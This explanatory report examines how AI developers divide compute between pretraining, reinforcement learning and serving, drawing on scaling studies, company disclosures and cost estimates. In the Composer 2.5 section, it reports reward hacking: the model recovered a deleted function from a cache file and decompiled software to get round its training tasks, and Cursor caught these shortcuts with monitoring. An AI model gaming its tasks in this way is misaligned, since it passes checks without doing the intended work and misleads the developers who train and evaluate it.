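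The $294,000 figure still showed that earlier guesses were too high. Epoch AI had cited an estimate of about $1 million for R1's reasoning training, or 20% of the cost of pretraining. That estimate was off by more than a factor of three, even though DeepSeek had published far more about its method than OpenAI had about o1. Outside estimates of RL spending at the American companies could be wrong by at least as much.

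Some developers used even less RL. Epoch AI calculates that RL for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning took less than 0.01% as much compute as pretraining its base model, and RL for Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra took less than 1%. Both models had first been trained on reasoning written by other companies' models, so they benefited from training those companies had already done. A good test score therefore doesn't show how much RL a developer used.

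### From a few per cent to more than pretraining

Spending on RL still had much room to grow. In January 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that every company was still spending little on RL, and that raising spending from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for "huge gains". He added that companies were already working to raise spending to hundreds of millions of dollars, and then billions.

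OpenAI's o3 followed o1 by about four months. A chart in o3's launch video shows a tenfold increase in training compute between the two, which Epoch AI takes to mean RL compute. In May 2025 Epoch AI projected that if RL compute kept growing tenfold every few months, it would reach the level of the largest training runs within about a year. After that it could grow only as fast as total training compute, about fourfold a year.

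xAI seems to have reached this point in two months. At the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025, it showed a chart on which RL compute appears about level with pretraining compute, as Ord describes in *How Well Does RL Scale?*. In October, Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached that level but were probably close.

How much a increase in RL adds to total training compute depends on how large RL already is relative to pretraining. If RL compute is a fraction x of pretraining compute, a tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by (1 + 10x) ÷ (1 + x). At x = 0.01, the total rises by about 9%, from 1.01 to 1.10 times the pretraining compute. At x = 1, it rises 5.5-fold, from 2 to 11 times the pretraining compute.

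| RL compared with pretraining | Example | Total training compute after ten times more RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Ord's illustration for o1 | 1.09 times |
| 5% | DeepSeek's R1 | 1.4 times |
| 100% | xAI's Grok 4 | 5.5 times |
| 570% | Cursor's Composer 2.5 | 8.7 times |

The last row comes from Cursor, which has been unusually open about its training. For Composer 1.5, released in February 2026, it increased RL twentyfold on the same base model. Post-training then used more compute than the base model's pretraining, according to Digital Applied. Composer 2.5 followed in May, built on Kimi K2.5, a freely downloadable model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Creeta reports in *Composer 2.5 hits near-frontier at 60 lower spend*, based on Cursor's launch graphic, that about 85% of the total compute went into Cursor's own training and RL. Cursor's share would then be nearly six times Moonshot's,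 although it may include some further pretraining on code as well as RL.

Cursor's share is high partly because Moonshot had already paid for the base model, so Cursor had no reason to save money for pretraining. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for both pretraining and post-training, yet by SemiAnalysis's estimates for the end of 2026, they too use far more compute for post-training.

RL also becomes more expensive as rollouts get longer and training needs harder tasks, which a count of training steps doesn't measure. Composer 2.5's rollouts could run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, according to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, several times the maximum DeepSeek allowed for R1-Zero. As training went on, the model began to solve most of its problems, and it could learn nothing more from those it always solved. Cursor therefore selected and created harder tasks during the run, and used 25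 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2. In one type of synthetic task, an agent removed a feature from a working program, and the model had to rebuild it and was scored using the program's own tests.

Good tasks are hard to make, even with plenty of chips. In one task, Cursor's Composer 2.5 recovered a deleted function's definition from a leftover cache file instead of working it out. In another, it decompiled a program to reconstruct part of some third-party software. Cursor found these shortcuts with monitoring tools. If it had missed them, further training would have made the model better at finding such shortcuts.

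### The shape of the returns

Whether a larger RL budget is worth the money depends on how much it improves the model. For pretraining, developers could use scaling laws to predict the improvement. Khatri and colleagues tried to develop a similar method for RL, in experiments that used more than 400,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's GB200s. In most of them, they trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems and measured how often it solved similar problems it had not seen in training.

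The results followed an S-shaped curve:

score = start + (ceiling − start) ÷ (1 + (M ÷ C)ᴮ)

C is the RL compute used so far, and M is the amount at which the model has made half of its possible gain. B sets how steeply the curve climbs. If B is 1, a model has made 9% of its possible gain at a tenth of M, 50% at M, 91% at ten times M and 99% at a hundred times M. In that case, a tenfold increase in compute adds 41% of the possible gain when it starts from M, but only 8% when it starts from ten times M. A straight line through the middle of the curve, like the one on OpenAI's chart for o1, would not show this difference.

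To test the curve, the researchers fitted it to the first 50,000 chip-hours of a long run and predicted the rest. The model's scores stayed close to the prediction up to 100,000 hours. Such predictions can help a developer with few chips stop an unpromising method early. They also help developers avoid the common mistake of choosing a method because it looks better in short runs, since some of those methods had lower ceilings.

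Larger batches of questions and room for longer rollouts raised the ceiling, although both slowed progress at first. The formula for turning scores into updates also affected the ceiling. The software that generated rollouts and the software that learned from them gave slightly different probabilities for the same token. Calculating the model's last layer more precisely in both addressed this mismatch and raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, one of the largest gains.

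Other choices, such as how to normalise advantages and whether generators and trainers wait for each other, mainly changed how quickly the model approached its ceiling. The division between choices that affect the ceiling and choices that affect speed is not entirely clean. When Khatri and colleagues combined their best choices into one method, ScaleRL, and then reversed them one at a time, most versions ended up near the same ceiling and differed mainly in efficiency.

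Model size had a larger effect than most of these refinements. A much bigger model, Meta's Llama 4 Scout, did better than the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth as much RL compute. The ceiling in the formula applies to one model and one set of problems, so a developer who reaches it can still improve results with harder tasks or a stronger base model, though a stronger base usually requires more pretraining.

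### Dividing a budget between pretraining and RL

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this tradeoff directly in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. They used chess because training dozens of large language models in different ways would cost too much. They pretrained small models, with 5 million to 1 billion parameters, to predict the next move in human games from the website Lichess. They then taught the models to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and finally trained them by RL on chess puzzles, rewarding a model only if it found every move of the solution.

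From 36 combinations of pretraining and RL, the researchers derived a joint scaling law:

score = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C − 20)

L is the pretrained model's error in predicting moves, N its number of parameters and T the number of tokens it trained on. C is the RL compute in FLOP. f(L) is the expected score at 10²⁰ FLOP of RL, where the second term is zero. The factor g is the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute.

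Pretraining appears twice in the law. A model that predicted human moves better scored higher after the same amount of RL, and a model that had seen more games improved faster as RL increased. Pretraining and RL therefore partly complement each other. In these experiments, RL on a poorly pretrained model was a bad use of compute, and further pretraining of an already good model brought smaller and smaller gains.

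The best share of total compute for RL rose slowly with the budget, from about 20% where a 50-million-parameter model was the best choice to 28% where a 680-million-parameter model was. If that carried over to large language models, R1's 5% would have been too low and Grok 4's half rather high. But the calculation stops at 10²¹ FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of the compute used in the largest training runs of 2025, and nobody knows whether the trend continues that far. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (Patel, Confavreux and colleagues, 2026) gives one reason it might not. In its simplified model of training, the best RL share can rise with the budget and then fall again.

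The first half of the law has more support outside chess. Shen and colleagues trained a language model with 1 billion parameters on mathematical text and saved 14 versions between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens. The versions with more pretraining again scored higher after RL and gained more from each increase. Rush writes in *A technical report on Composer 2* that better prediction after pretraining also led to better performance after RL in Cursor's far larger model.

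The chess models also provide evidence in an old dispute over whether RL teaches a model anything new. On easy puzzles, RL mostly reinforced good moves that the model was already likely to choose. On hard ones, it sometimes raised the probability of correct moves that the model had almost never chosen, but it also reinforced wrong moves. RL clearly improved the chance of solving a puzzle on one try, but for the larger models it barely changed the chance of solving it at least once in 16 tries. More pretraining often improved that chance more. A developer who has a good checker and can run many attempts can therefore get some of the benefit of RL without using it.

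### Ord's case against scaling RL further

Ord argues that RL is an inefficient way to turn compute into ability once it stops being a small part of the total. He compares two plots in OpenAI's o1 announcement. Using 100 times more inference compute raised o1's AIME score by about 60 percentage points, but using 100 times more RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Because the RL line is roughly half as steep on a logarithmic scale, RL needs about twice as many tenfold increases in compute for the same gain. Matching the gain from 100 times more inference compute therefore takes about 10,000 times more RL compute.

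OpenAI's later results fit this pattern. On the training chart for o3, the score on a version of the AIME rises from about 26% to 88% as RL increases 10,000-fold. By Ord's rule, ten times more RL should also improve performance about as much as using three times more tokens per answer. He found roughly that advantage for o3 over o1, and again for GPT-5 over o3 on two other tests, although he had to assume that GPT-5 received ten times more RL than o3.

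Ord attributes RL's poor returns to how little information it provides. In pretraining, every token corrects the model's prediction. In RL, a rollout of 10,000 tokens may end in a single grade of right or wrong, which carries at most one bit of information. If the model succeeds only once in a hundred tries, the average grade carries less than a tenth of a bit. Ord puts the information per FLOP at less than a ten-thousandth of what pretraining provides, which helps explain why each improvement takes so much compute. RL is still useful because the information concerns exactly what the developer wants the model to do, and because a model can discover solutions that no human text contains.

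Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more pretraining compute. Ord equates this with about 1,000 times more inference compute, which by his rule would require a million times more RL compute. His conversion from pretraining to inference is weakly supported, and using the rate that Jones measured on the board game Hex lowers the result to about 50,000 times. Either increase is far out of reach for a company that already spends as much on RL as on pretraining.

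None of this mattered much while RL used little compute. The step from o1 to o3 may have added only about 9% to total training compute, and it let OpenAI reach the same scores with about a third of the tokens. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, the same proportional increase in RL adds nine times the pretraining compute. Using two thirds fewer tokens makes up for that only if answering users would otherwise have taken more than about 13 times the pretraining compute. For a model the size of V3, that is about 58 billion answers of 10,000 tokens, or 58 for each of OpenAI's users. A company with a billion users might well accept that, but a small developer would never save enough compute to make up for it.

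### What the data can support

In a February 2026 reply to Ord, Epoch AI agreed that extra inference is often more efficient for tasks a model can already do. But it doubted the figure of 10,000, because OpenAI's chart has no numbers on its compute axis and only a few points from which to estimate a slope.

Epoch AI's more important objection is that the slope depends on the training method. Khatri and colleagues found that ScaleRL improved more than twice as much as GRPO with each tenfold increase in compute. If OpenAI's slope doubled too, 100 times more RL would help as much as 100 times more inference, and the gap Ord described would vanish. In the chess results, the slope also depended on the amount of pretraining. Cursor's engineers have tried to reduce the shortage of information. When Composer 2.5 made an identifiable mistake in a long rollout, such as calling a tool that did not exist,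 they trained it on a short hint at that point, in addition to the score for the whole rollout.

None of this proves that the leading companies have improved on Ord's slope. ScaleRL showed its advantage in much smaller runs than those for o1 or o3, and OpenAI may already have used some of the same improvements. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI had little reason to economise while RL was a minor cost, which is plausible but hard to check from outside. Ord measured one slope for one company's models on a few tests, so it would be a mistake to treat it as a general law of RL.

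In October 2025 he forecast that RL might grow another tenfold beyond GPT-5, and that this would be "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling". He seems to have been right about the cost. Cursor's RL now uses more compute than the pretraining of its underlying model, and post-training has become the largest use of compute at OpenAI and Anthropic.

He was too pessimistic about what developers would do next. They kept increasing RL after it stopped being cheap, and their models kept getting better. Composer 2.5 has the same base model as Composer 2, but Cursor says it is substantially better because of more training, harder tasks and new methods. Cognition, another maker of programming agents, reports in *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* that its model also kept improving as RL ran for more steps, though it had begun to overthink and to check its own work too often. Both companies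 work mainly on software, where tests supply a reliable score, so their results provide little evidence about RL on tasks that are harder to judge.

Besides using RL, Cursor is working with SpaceXAI to train a much larger model from scratch with ten times the total compute.

At o1's slope, the fourfold yearly growth in compute that Epoch AI expected after parity would add only about ten percentage points a year on a test like the AIME. OpenAI gained more than that in the four months between o1 and o3. The models of 2026 have also improved too much for growth at that slope to be the whole explanation. In the British cyberattack test, for instance, Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed most of the steps, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5, released about seven months earlier, stalled at a low level. Developers may have found ways to get more improvement from each increase in RL compute, or more of the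 gains may have come from stronger base models, better tasks and longer thinking. Without training curves that have numbers on both axes, outsiders can't tell how much each contributed.

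## Do the strongest models still need the largest training clusters?

Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took considerably less. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed this on 4 December, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He added that some of these models had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. The largest training runs of 2025 had probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, so at least some leading models of 2026 used less training compute than those runs.

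On the same day, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), an essay mainly about how developers could agree to slow down. He also argued that a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in a single training run (机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). His reason is that better algorithms now contribute more to progress than bigger runs do.

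### What the figure covers

McCandlish confirmed on X that the figure includes RL, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. RL can now use more compute than pretraining, so a figure for pretraining alone would have left out much of the total.

"Most" leaves room for exceptions, though. Vladimir Nesov, an outsider who estimates the sizes of leading models, pointed out in a reply to backslashN that the statement would still be true if Mythos and Fable had used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. He thinks Opus 5.5 probably did too. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, which analyzes the unusually large improvement in Mythos Preview, also lists extra training compute as a likely factor. If Nesov is right, the exceptions include Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, the two released Claude models with the highest scores on Anthropic's capability index. The disclosure would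 then show that less than 10²⁶ FLOP is enough to train a model close to the frontier, but not that it is enough to train the very best models.

Outsiders had still been overestimating training compute. Nesov had put the first Opus 4 models at about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but he now thinks they took about 25,000 H100s' worth of compute, half his earlier figure. Anthropic had said in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet used less than 10²⁶ FLOP and cost a few tens of millions of dollars, but that it expected later models to be much bigger. Most of those later models have also stayed below 10²⁶ FLOP.

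A training run just under 10²⁶ FLOP is still large. Training DeepSeek-V3 used 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and took 2.8 million H800 chip-hours. At that efficiency, 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 85 million chip-hours, or 39,000 H800s running for three months. Renting them at $2 per chip-hour would cost about $170 million. A run a tenth that size would need 3,900 chips for the same period, roughly twice DeepSeek's cluster. "Less than 10²⁶" could describe either run, and the difference matters to a company that has trouble buying chips.

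Counting FLOP also understates the number of chips needed when much of the work is RL. Denain and Wu assume that RL runs chips at 5–20% of their top speed, compared with 15–35% for pretraining. If a developer splits its FLOP evenly between the two, with pretraining at 25% and RL at 10%, the job takes 1.75 times as much chip time as it would if all of it ran at pretraining's speed.

There is also no agreed rule on whether a model's training total should include the training of a larger model that wrote some of its data. Nesov speculates that Opus 4.8 learned partly from the base model of the larger Mythos 5. If so, Opus 4.8's modest total would depend on the bigger run that trained that base model.

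McCandlish was arguing for a lower legal threshold for regulating models, so he had a reason to publish the number. But he also expects that threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, and he admits that the disclosure hurts Anthropic competitively, which makes the claim more believable. The claim is only weak evidence about other developers. IT之家 reports that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals, although Anthropic cannot see their figures.

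### Better models from the same pretraining

Kaplan's essay also compares models by their pretraining loss, which measures how badly a base model predicts text. For each token in a test passage, researchers look up the probability the model gave to the token that really came next. They then average the negative logarithms of these probabilities, as Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains:

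loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

A model that gave every correct token a probability of 40% would have a loss of about 0.92, and at 50% the loss would be 0.69. Developers measure this loss before RL begins, so RL can't be the reason for a lower loss.

The table lists this loss alongside each model's score on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The figures come from Kaplan's charts, as reported by 机器之心.

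| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |

Each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so Claude's smaller losses are not necessarily better than GPT's. In *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Faisal (2026) notes that only the shapes of the two curves are comparable.

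The three Sonnet models have nearly the same pretraining loss, yet their scores rise by more than ten points. OpenAI's o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o, though their losses are almost the same. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Kaplan concludes that pretraining loss sets something like a minimum for what a model can do, and that RL can raise the model far above it.

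The Sonnet losses are probably so close because the three models share a base model or have very similar ones. If so, the comparison is cleaner, since little besides the later training changed, and one pretraining run may have supported several releases over eight months. A developer that reuses a base model this way still needs its pretraining cluster to train that model, but needs it less often.

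Loss also doesn't measure compute. o3 was trained with much more RL than GPT-4o, and the loss column doesn't include that work. The comparison therefore shows that pretraining alone no longer determines how capable a model is, but not that capable models take little compute to train. Kaplan's team also tested Claude models in their best internal set-up and OpenAI's models in their public one. That could distort a comparison between Claude and GPT, but it doesn't affect the gap between GPT-4.5 and o3.

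A more serious limitation is that all of Kaplan's best examples date from mid-2024 to spring 2025, when developers were first applying large amounts of RL to base models they already had. Since then, loss and capability have mostly improved together. Claude's score rose 39 points between 3.7 Sonnet and Fable 5.2, while its loss fell from 0.279 to 0.237. The two still don't always move together. An unreleased Anthropic model from August 2026 had a lower loss than Opus 5.5 (0.238 against 0.243) but also a slightly lower score. Even so, the 2026 models alone give no reason to conclude that pretraining has stopped mattering.

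GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, very likely took less training compute than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. Epoch AI explains why with hypothetical figures. Suppose OpenAI spent $200 million on pretraining GPT-4.5 and $2 million on post-training. With the new reasoning methods, it could produce a model about as good by spending $20 million on pretraining and the same $2 million on post-training. Any further money was better spent on post-training, where a small sum still bought a large improvement.

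OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5 and produced a better model than either GPT-4.5 or GPT-5, but Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time. Rollouts from a bigger model take longer and cost more, each experiment ties up more chips, and Anthropic's models were already better than OpenAI's at programming. So GPT-5's training run was smaller partly because OpenAI was short of time and compute for experiments, and partly because it had a better method.

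In the two and a half years after GPT-4's release, most of the best models, not just OpenAI's, used less than three times as much training compute as GPT-4, even though the largest runs grew about fivefold a year. Some of those large runs, including the one for Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, produced models that weren't clearly better than their rivals, so for a while the company with the largest run often didn't have the best model.

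Epoch AI did not expect this to last, because post-training would soon no longer be a small part of total training compute. It forecast that GPT-6 would take more compute to train than GPT-4.5.

### Pretraining starts improving again

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), a later post by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, bears on this forecast. It gives the loss of OpenAI's models back to GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed set of code from OpenAI's codebase that the company had kept out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

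The loss then barely changed for nearly three years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2 was hardly better at prediction than GPT-4, and infers that almost all of OpenAI's progress between them, except for GPT-4.5, came from post-training and reasoning. The loss began to fall with GPT-5.3. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 0.761 in November 2026, and an unreleased model had reached 0.732.

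*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to this record. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is seven times as fast. 机器之心 reports that the plausible range for this speedup is about four to ten times. At the old rate, getting from GPT-4's loss to GPT-6.2 Astra's would have taken nearly seven years.

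The curve plots loss against date, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI achieved this by building bigger clusters. Raschka would like to see the same plot with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. Without it, outsiders can only make a rough estimate. OpenAI used to increase training compute about a hundredfold with each full generation, so GPT-4.5, half a generation after GPT-4, would have taken about ten times as much. Its loss was about 0.034 lower. From GPT-4.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, the loss fell by another 0.115. If each tenfold increase in compute lowers loss by 0.034, that second drop would take 10^(0.115 ÷ 0.034), or about 2,400, times GPT-4.5's compute.

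No company increased its training runs that much in 21 months. If OpenAI's training compute had grown fivefold a year, as the largest runs have, it would have had about 17 times as much as for GPT-4.5, enough for a drop of about 0.04, or around a third of the actual drop. The estimate is crude, and the tenfold step is a guess from past practice. In one respect it probably overstates the effect of compute, because some of the gain at GPT-4.5 must have come from two years of better methods. Even if the estimate is off by a factor of two, compute alone doesn't explain the acceleration, although it could well have contributed.

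Something else also improved, perhaps the algorithms or the choice of training text. Because OpenAI tests on code, a base model trained on more code would do better on this measure without necessarily being better at everything. According to Mowshowitz, Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape comes from how the measurement was done. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI's test set is small and that the company changed how it splits text into tokens after GPT-4.

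Anthropic's data make an artefact less likely, because its curve has the same bend on different text. The loss was 0.279 for three Sonnet models in a row, then fell to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026 and 0.225 for an internal model in November. According to McCandlish, most of the Claude models released while the loss was falling used less than 10²⁶ FLOP.

Nesov attributes this to new pretraining methods that arrived during 2026 and improved models about as much as tripling the compute would. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as he guesses, an equally good model would now take about 10²⁶. A smaller developer that learns these methods could therefore match last summer's best model. A leading developer will presumably use them in a run as large as before and move further ahead.

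People inside the companies act as though large pretraining runs still matter. On 30 November Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would postpone pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks as a safety measure. Delaying the run would do little to slow development if the run made little difference. According to overfeed.news's summary of Pachocki's post, OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at a loss of about 0.76, and more transformative abilities should follow at around 0.68 to 0.70. This forecast is based on one company's experience, and the same models also received far more RL than their predecessors.

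Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, take nearly the opposite view. They find it plausible that today's base models are already good enough, and that post-training alone could turn one into an AI researcher better than any human. But they say it's unclear to what extent further post-training depends on better base models. The chess experiments described earlier are some evidence against this view, since models with more pretraining gained more from each increase in RL, though those models were tiny. METR's comparison favors the view, because the capability index has not sped up nearly as much as the loss, so ability doesn't rise at a fixed rate as base models improve.

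The old rule that the best model comes from the largest final training run has failed several times since 2024. A developer can reach the frontier, or come close to it, with a run much smaller than the largest. It is still unclear whether the single best model at a given time can come from such a run, because Anthropic's own best models are the most likely exceptions to its figure, and OpenAI has not given a FLOP figure for its curve.

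### The research behind a small run

Kaplan plays down the size of single runs, but he does not think that Anthropic could manage with fewer chips. He calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need so much of it for experiments, synthetic data and RL. Anthropic's spending supports his view. It spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. At the $170 million estimated above, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost less than 2% of that. Much of the rest pays for serving users rather than research, but the final run is clearly a small part of the total.

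Denain and Wu's estimates of OpenAI's 2024 spending separate research and development from serving. They put final runs at about $500 million of the roughly $5 billion spent on research and development, the tenth mentioned earlier. If Anthropic had the same ratio, a year with one $170 million run would involve $1.7 billion of research compute. MiniMax and Z.ai, the two Chinese developers in the same analysis, show a similar pattern on far smaller research budgets of $141 million and $216 million, respectively.

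Much of MiniMax's higher share, about 23%, comes from its video generator, Hailuo. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12%, level with Z.ai's. That figure is too low, because Denain and Wu could remove the cost of training Hailuo but not the cost of the research behind it. Still, the drop weakens the case that followers can skip some of the research, since MiniMax was the only one of the three companies that fitted that idea.

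A final training run that uses little compute needs a lot of research, partly because research is how developers reduce the compute it needs. To get the same ability from a third of the FLOP, a developer has to find the right method among many that fail, and test the promising ones on models large enough to show whether they work. This shifts compute from the final run to the experiments before it.

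How much compute those experiments require is disputed. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) catalogued past innovations in training and concluded that researchers could have made half of them even if limited to eight H100 chips or to the compute used to train GPT-2 in 2019. If so, a small laboratory with good ideas is at less of a disadvantage than the spending figures suggest. But this count gives minor and major innovations equal weight. Some of the most valuable changes, such as the switch to the transformer architecture that language models now use, help much more in large runs than in small ones. A laboratory with eight chips may be able to develop such a change but not to measure how much it helps at scale.

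Followers have an easier task because they know the goal is reachable and can often find out roughly how to reach it. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracked the least training compute used to reach each level of ability. Between 2023 and 2025, this fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year, compared with about three in earlier research that covered only pretraining. If it keeps falling by a factor of 16, matching a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP a year from now, less than twice what DeepSeek used to pretrain V3. Part of this fall comes from followers training on the leaders' outputs, so it depends on someone else having paid for the original research. These rates also describe catching up with a fixed level of ability, while the leaders keep improving their models.

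RL has also become more expensive since R1's reasoning training, which cost $294,000. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, argued in November 2026 that full post-training is moving out of reach of smaller groups. The size of the leading labs' programmes makes this plausible. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic runs thousands of RL environments, which are sets of tasks with the software to run and score them. People have to build each environment and check it for loopholes, and generating rollouts in it takes chips. A small group can still train a finished open model further on one narrow skill, but repeating the whole process for a general model is much harder.

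Research still needs a large stock of chips, even where the final training run has shrunk. But those chips do not all have to be in one cluster. A thousand experiments on 50 chips each use as many chips as one run on 50,000, and they can be spread across a dozen buildings.

### What has to be in one place

Pretraining is hard to spread across distant sites because each chip's work depends on the latest results from all the others. In each update, groups of chips process different passages of text and calculate how the parameters should change. They have to combine these changes before any group can start the next update. DeepSeek-V3's pretraining took roughly 235,000 updates over 54 days, or one every 20 seconds. A full set of changes for its 671 billion parameters, at two bytes each, is about 1.3 terabytes. Sending that over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, typical of a fast home or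 office, would take three hours.

Even very fast links between cities would solve only part of the problem. DeepSeek also split each copy of the model across many chips because one chip could not hold it, and these chips had to exchange intermediate results many times during each update.

Generating rollouts requires much less communication than pretraining. Each site needs a copy of the current model and some questions, and sends back the generated text with its scores. Judging by the length of the whole run, R1-Zero's training needed a new batch of 8,192 rollouts only about every 18 minutes. At 10,000 tokens per rollout, a batch is a few hundred megabytes, thousands of times less than the changes that pretraining chips exchange every 20 seconds.

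Sending out the updated model is the larger burden. R1's parameters also fill about 1.3 terabytes at two bytes each. That is too much to send over a home connection every 18 minutes, but it takes under two minutes at the 100 gigabits per second that a company can arrange between data centres. The sites can keep working with the previous version while the new one arrives. Their rollouts then come from a slightly outdated model, which the ratio ρ in the GRPO formula is meant to correct for, provided the delay stays short.

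Each scattered site has to hold the entire model. Even at one byte per parameter, R1 takes 671 gigabytes, and a server with eight H800s has only 640 gigabytes of memory. The smallest useful site for a model like R1 would therefore be two such servers with a fast connection between them, far more than a hobbyist owns. Updating the model also requires the same close connections as pretraining, so a developer still needs one proper cluster for that part.

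For INTELLECT-2, released in May 2025, the American company Prime Intellect let outsiders around the world contribute chips to generate rollouts, while a central group of chips updated the model. The model had 32 billion parameters, small enough to send over ordinary connections in minutes, and trained on 285,000 mathematics and programming problems. Because contributors might return faked or careless work, the company also built a way to check that each rollout came from the right model.

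The system worked, but the improvement was small. Prime Intellect had started from QwQ-32B, a reasoning model that Alibaba had already trained heavily with RL. The score on the 2024 AIME rose from 76.6% to 78.8%, and the score on an instruction-following test fell by about two points. These results are good evidence that distributed RL can run, but almost no evidence about whether it could produce a leading model. Prime Intellect trained a much stronger successor, the 106-billion-parameter INTELLECT-3, on 512 H200s in a single cluster.

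Pretraining has also been distributed, but on a more limited scale. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1 (2024) was trained on a trillion tokens at sites on three continents. The sites trained separately for a while before combining their results, so they needed to communicate much less often. The model had 10 billion parameters, so training took about 6 × 10²² FLOP, less than a thousandth of 10²⁶. The largest companies can more practically split training across their own data centres. Google trained its first Gemini Ultra model across several of its data centres, which it could connect far better than volunteers can connect theirs.

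A single giant cluster is therefore becoming less necessary for generating rollouts, a growing part of training, but it remains the practical choice for pretraining and for RL's updates. If generation takes about two thirds of RL's chip time, as in the earlier illustration, a developer could move that share elsewhere and keep the remaining third in its cluster. A developer with a large inference fleet doesn't need to build separate sites, because it can generate rollouts on that fleet when user demand is low.

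## How many chips does it take to run reasoning models for many users?

Serving a reasoning model takes more chips than serving an ordinary chatbot. In early 2025 DeepSeek served all its users with about 1,800 chips, slightly fewer than it had used to train the base model. It would have needed between 33,000 and 54,000 to give 100 million people ten long answers a day. Most of that increase comes from the number of tokens, but long answers also use the chips' memory less efficiently.

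### How a chip produces an answer

When a question arrives, the chips process all its tokens together. For each token, they calculate and store in memory a set of numbers that the model will use later. Engineers call this stage prefill and the stored numbers the KV cache (for "keys and values"). Prefill keeps the chips' arithmetic units busy because thousands of tokens go through at once.

The model then generates its answer one token at a time, in a stage called decode. As with RL rollouts, the chips must read the model's parameters from memory for each new token, so memory bandwidth usually limits the speed. They must also read the conversation's stored context, which grows with every token.

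Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works through an example of running Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. The model has a trillion parameters, which take up 500 gigabytes at half a byte each. The rack can read 576 terabytes a second, so reading every parameter once takes about 0.9 milliseconds. An 8,000-token conversation adds about 0.28 gigabytes of stored context.

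One reading of the parameters can serve every user who is waiting for a token, but each user's context has to be read separately. With B users at once, the amount of data the rack reads for each token it produces is

500 GB ÷ B + 0.28 GB

The chips read about 5.3 gigabytes per token with 100 users and less than 0.9 gigabytes with 870, so reading the same amount of data produces about six times as many tokens with the larger group. This is why a company with many users can serve each of them more cheaply than a company with few.

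The effect is especially strong for models like Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek's, which use only a small part of their parameters for any one token. A rack serving a single user would need to read only about 16 gigabytes of parameters per token. But different users' tokens need different parts of the model, so as users are added, the rack soon has to read nearly all of it. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) concludes that such models need significantly more simultaneous users to reach the same economy of scale. Serving a hundred users on the Kimi rack reduces the reading per token only to a third of what one user needs, while for a model that used all its parameters for every token, it would fall to nearly a hundredth.

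On this rack, adding users helps only up to around 870, when arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. Beyond that, each extra user slows everyone else down. Companies may have to stop earlier if users want fast answers. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* treats the tradeoff between the total number of tokens produced and the speed at which each user receives them as the basic one in every serving system. Epoch AI assumes that people will put up with about 35 tokens a second, but not much less.

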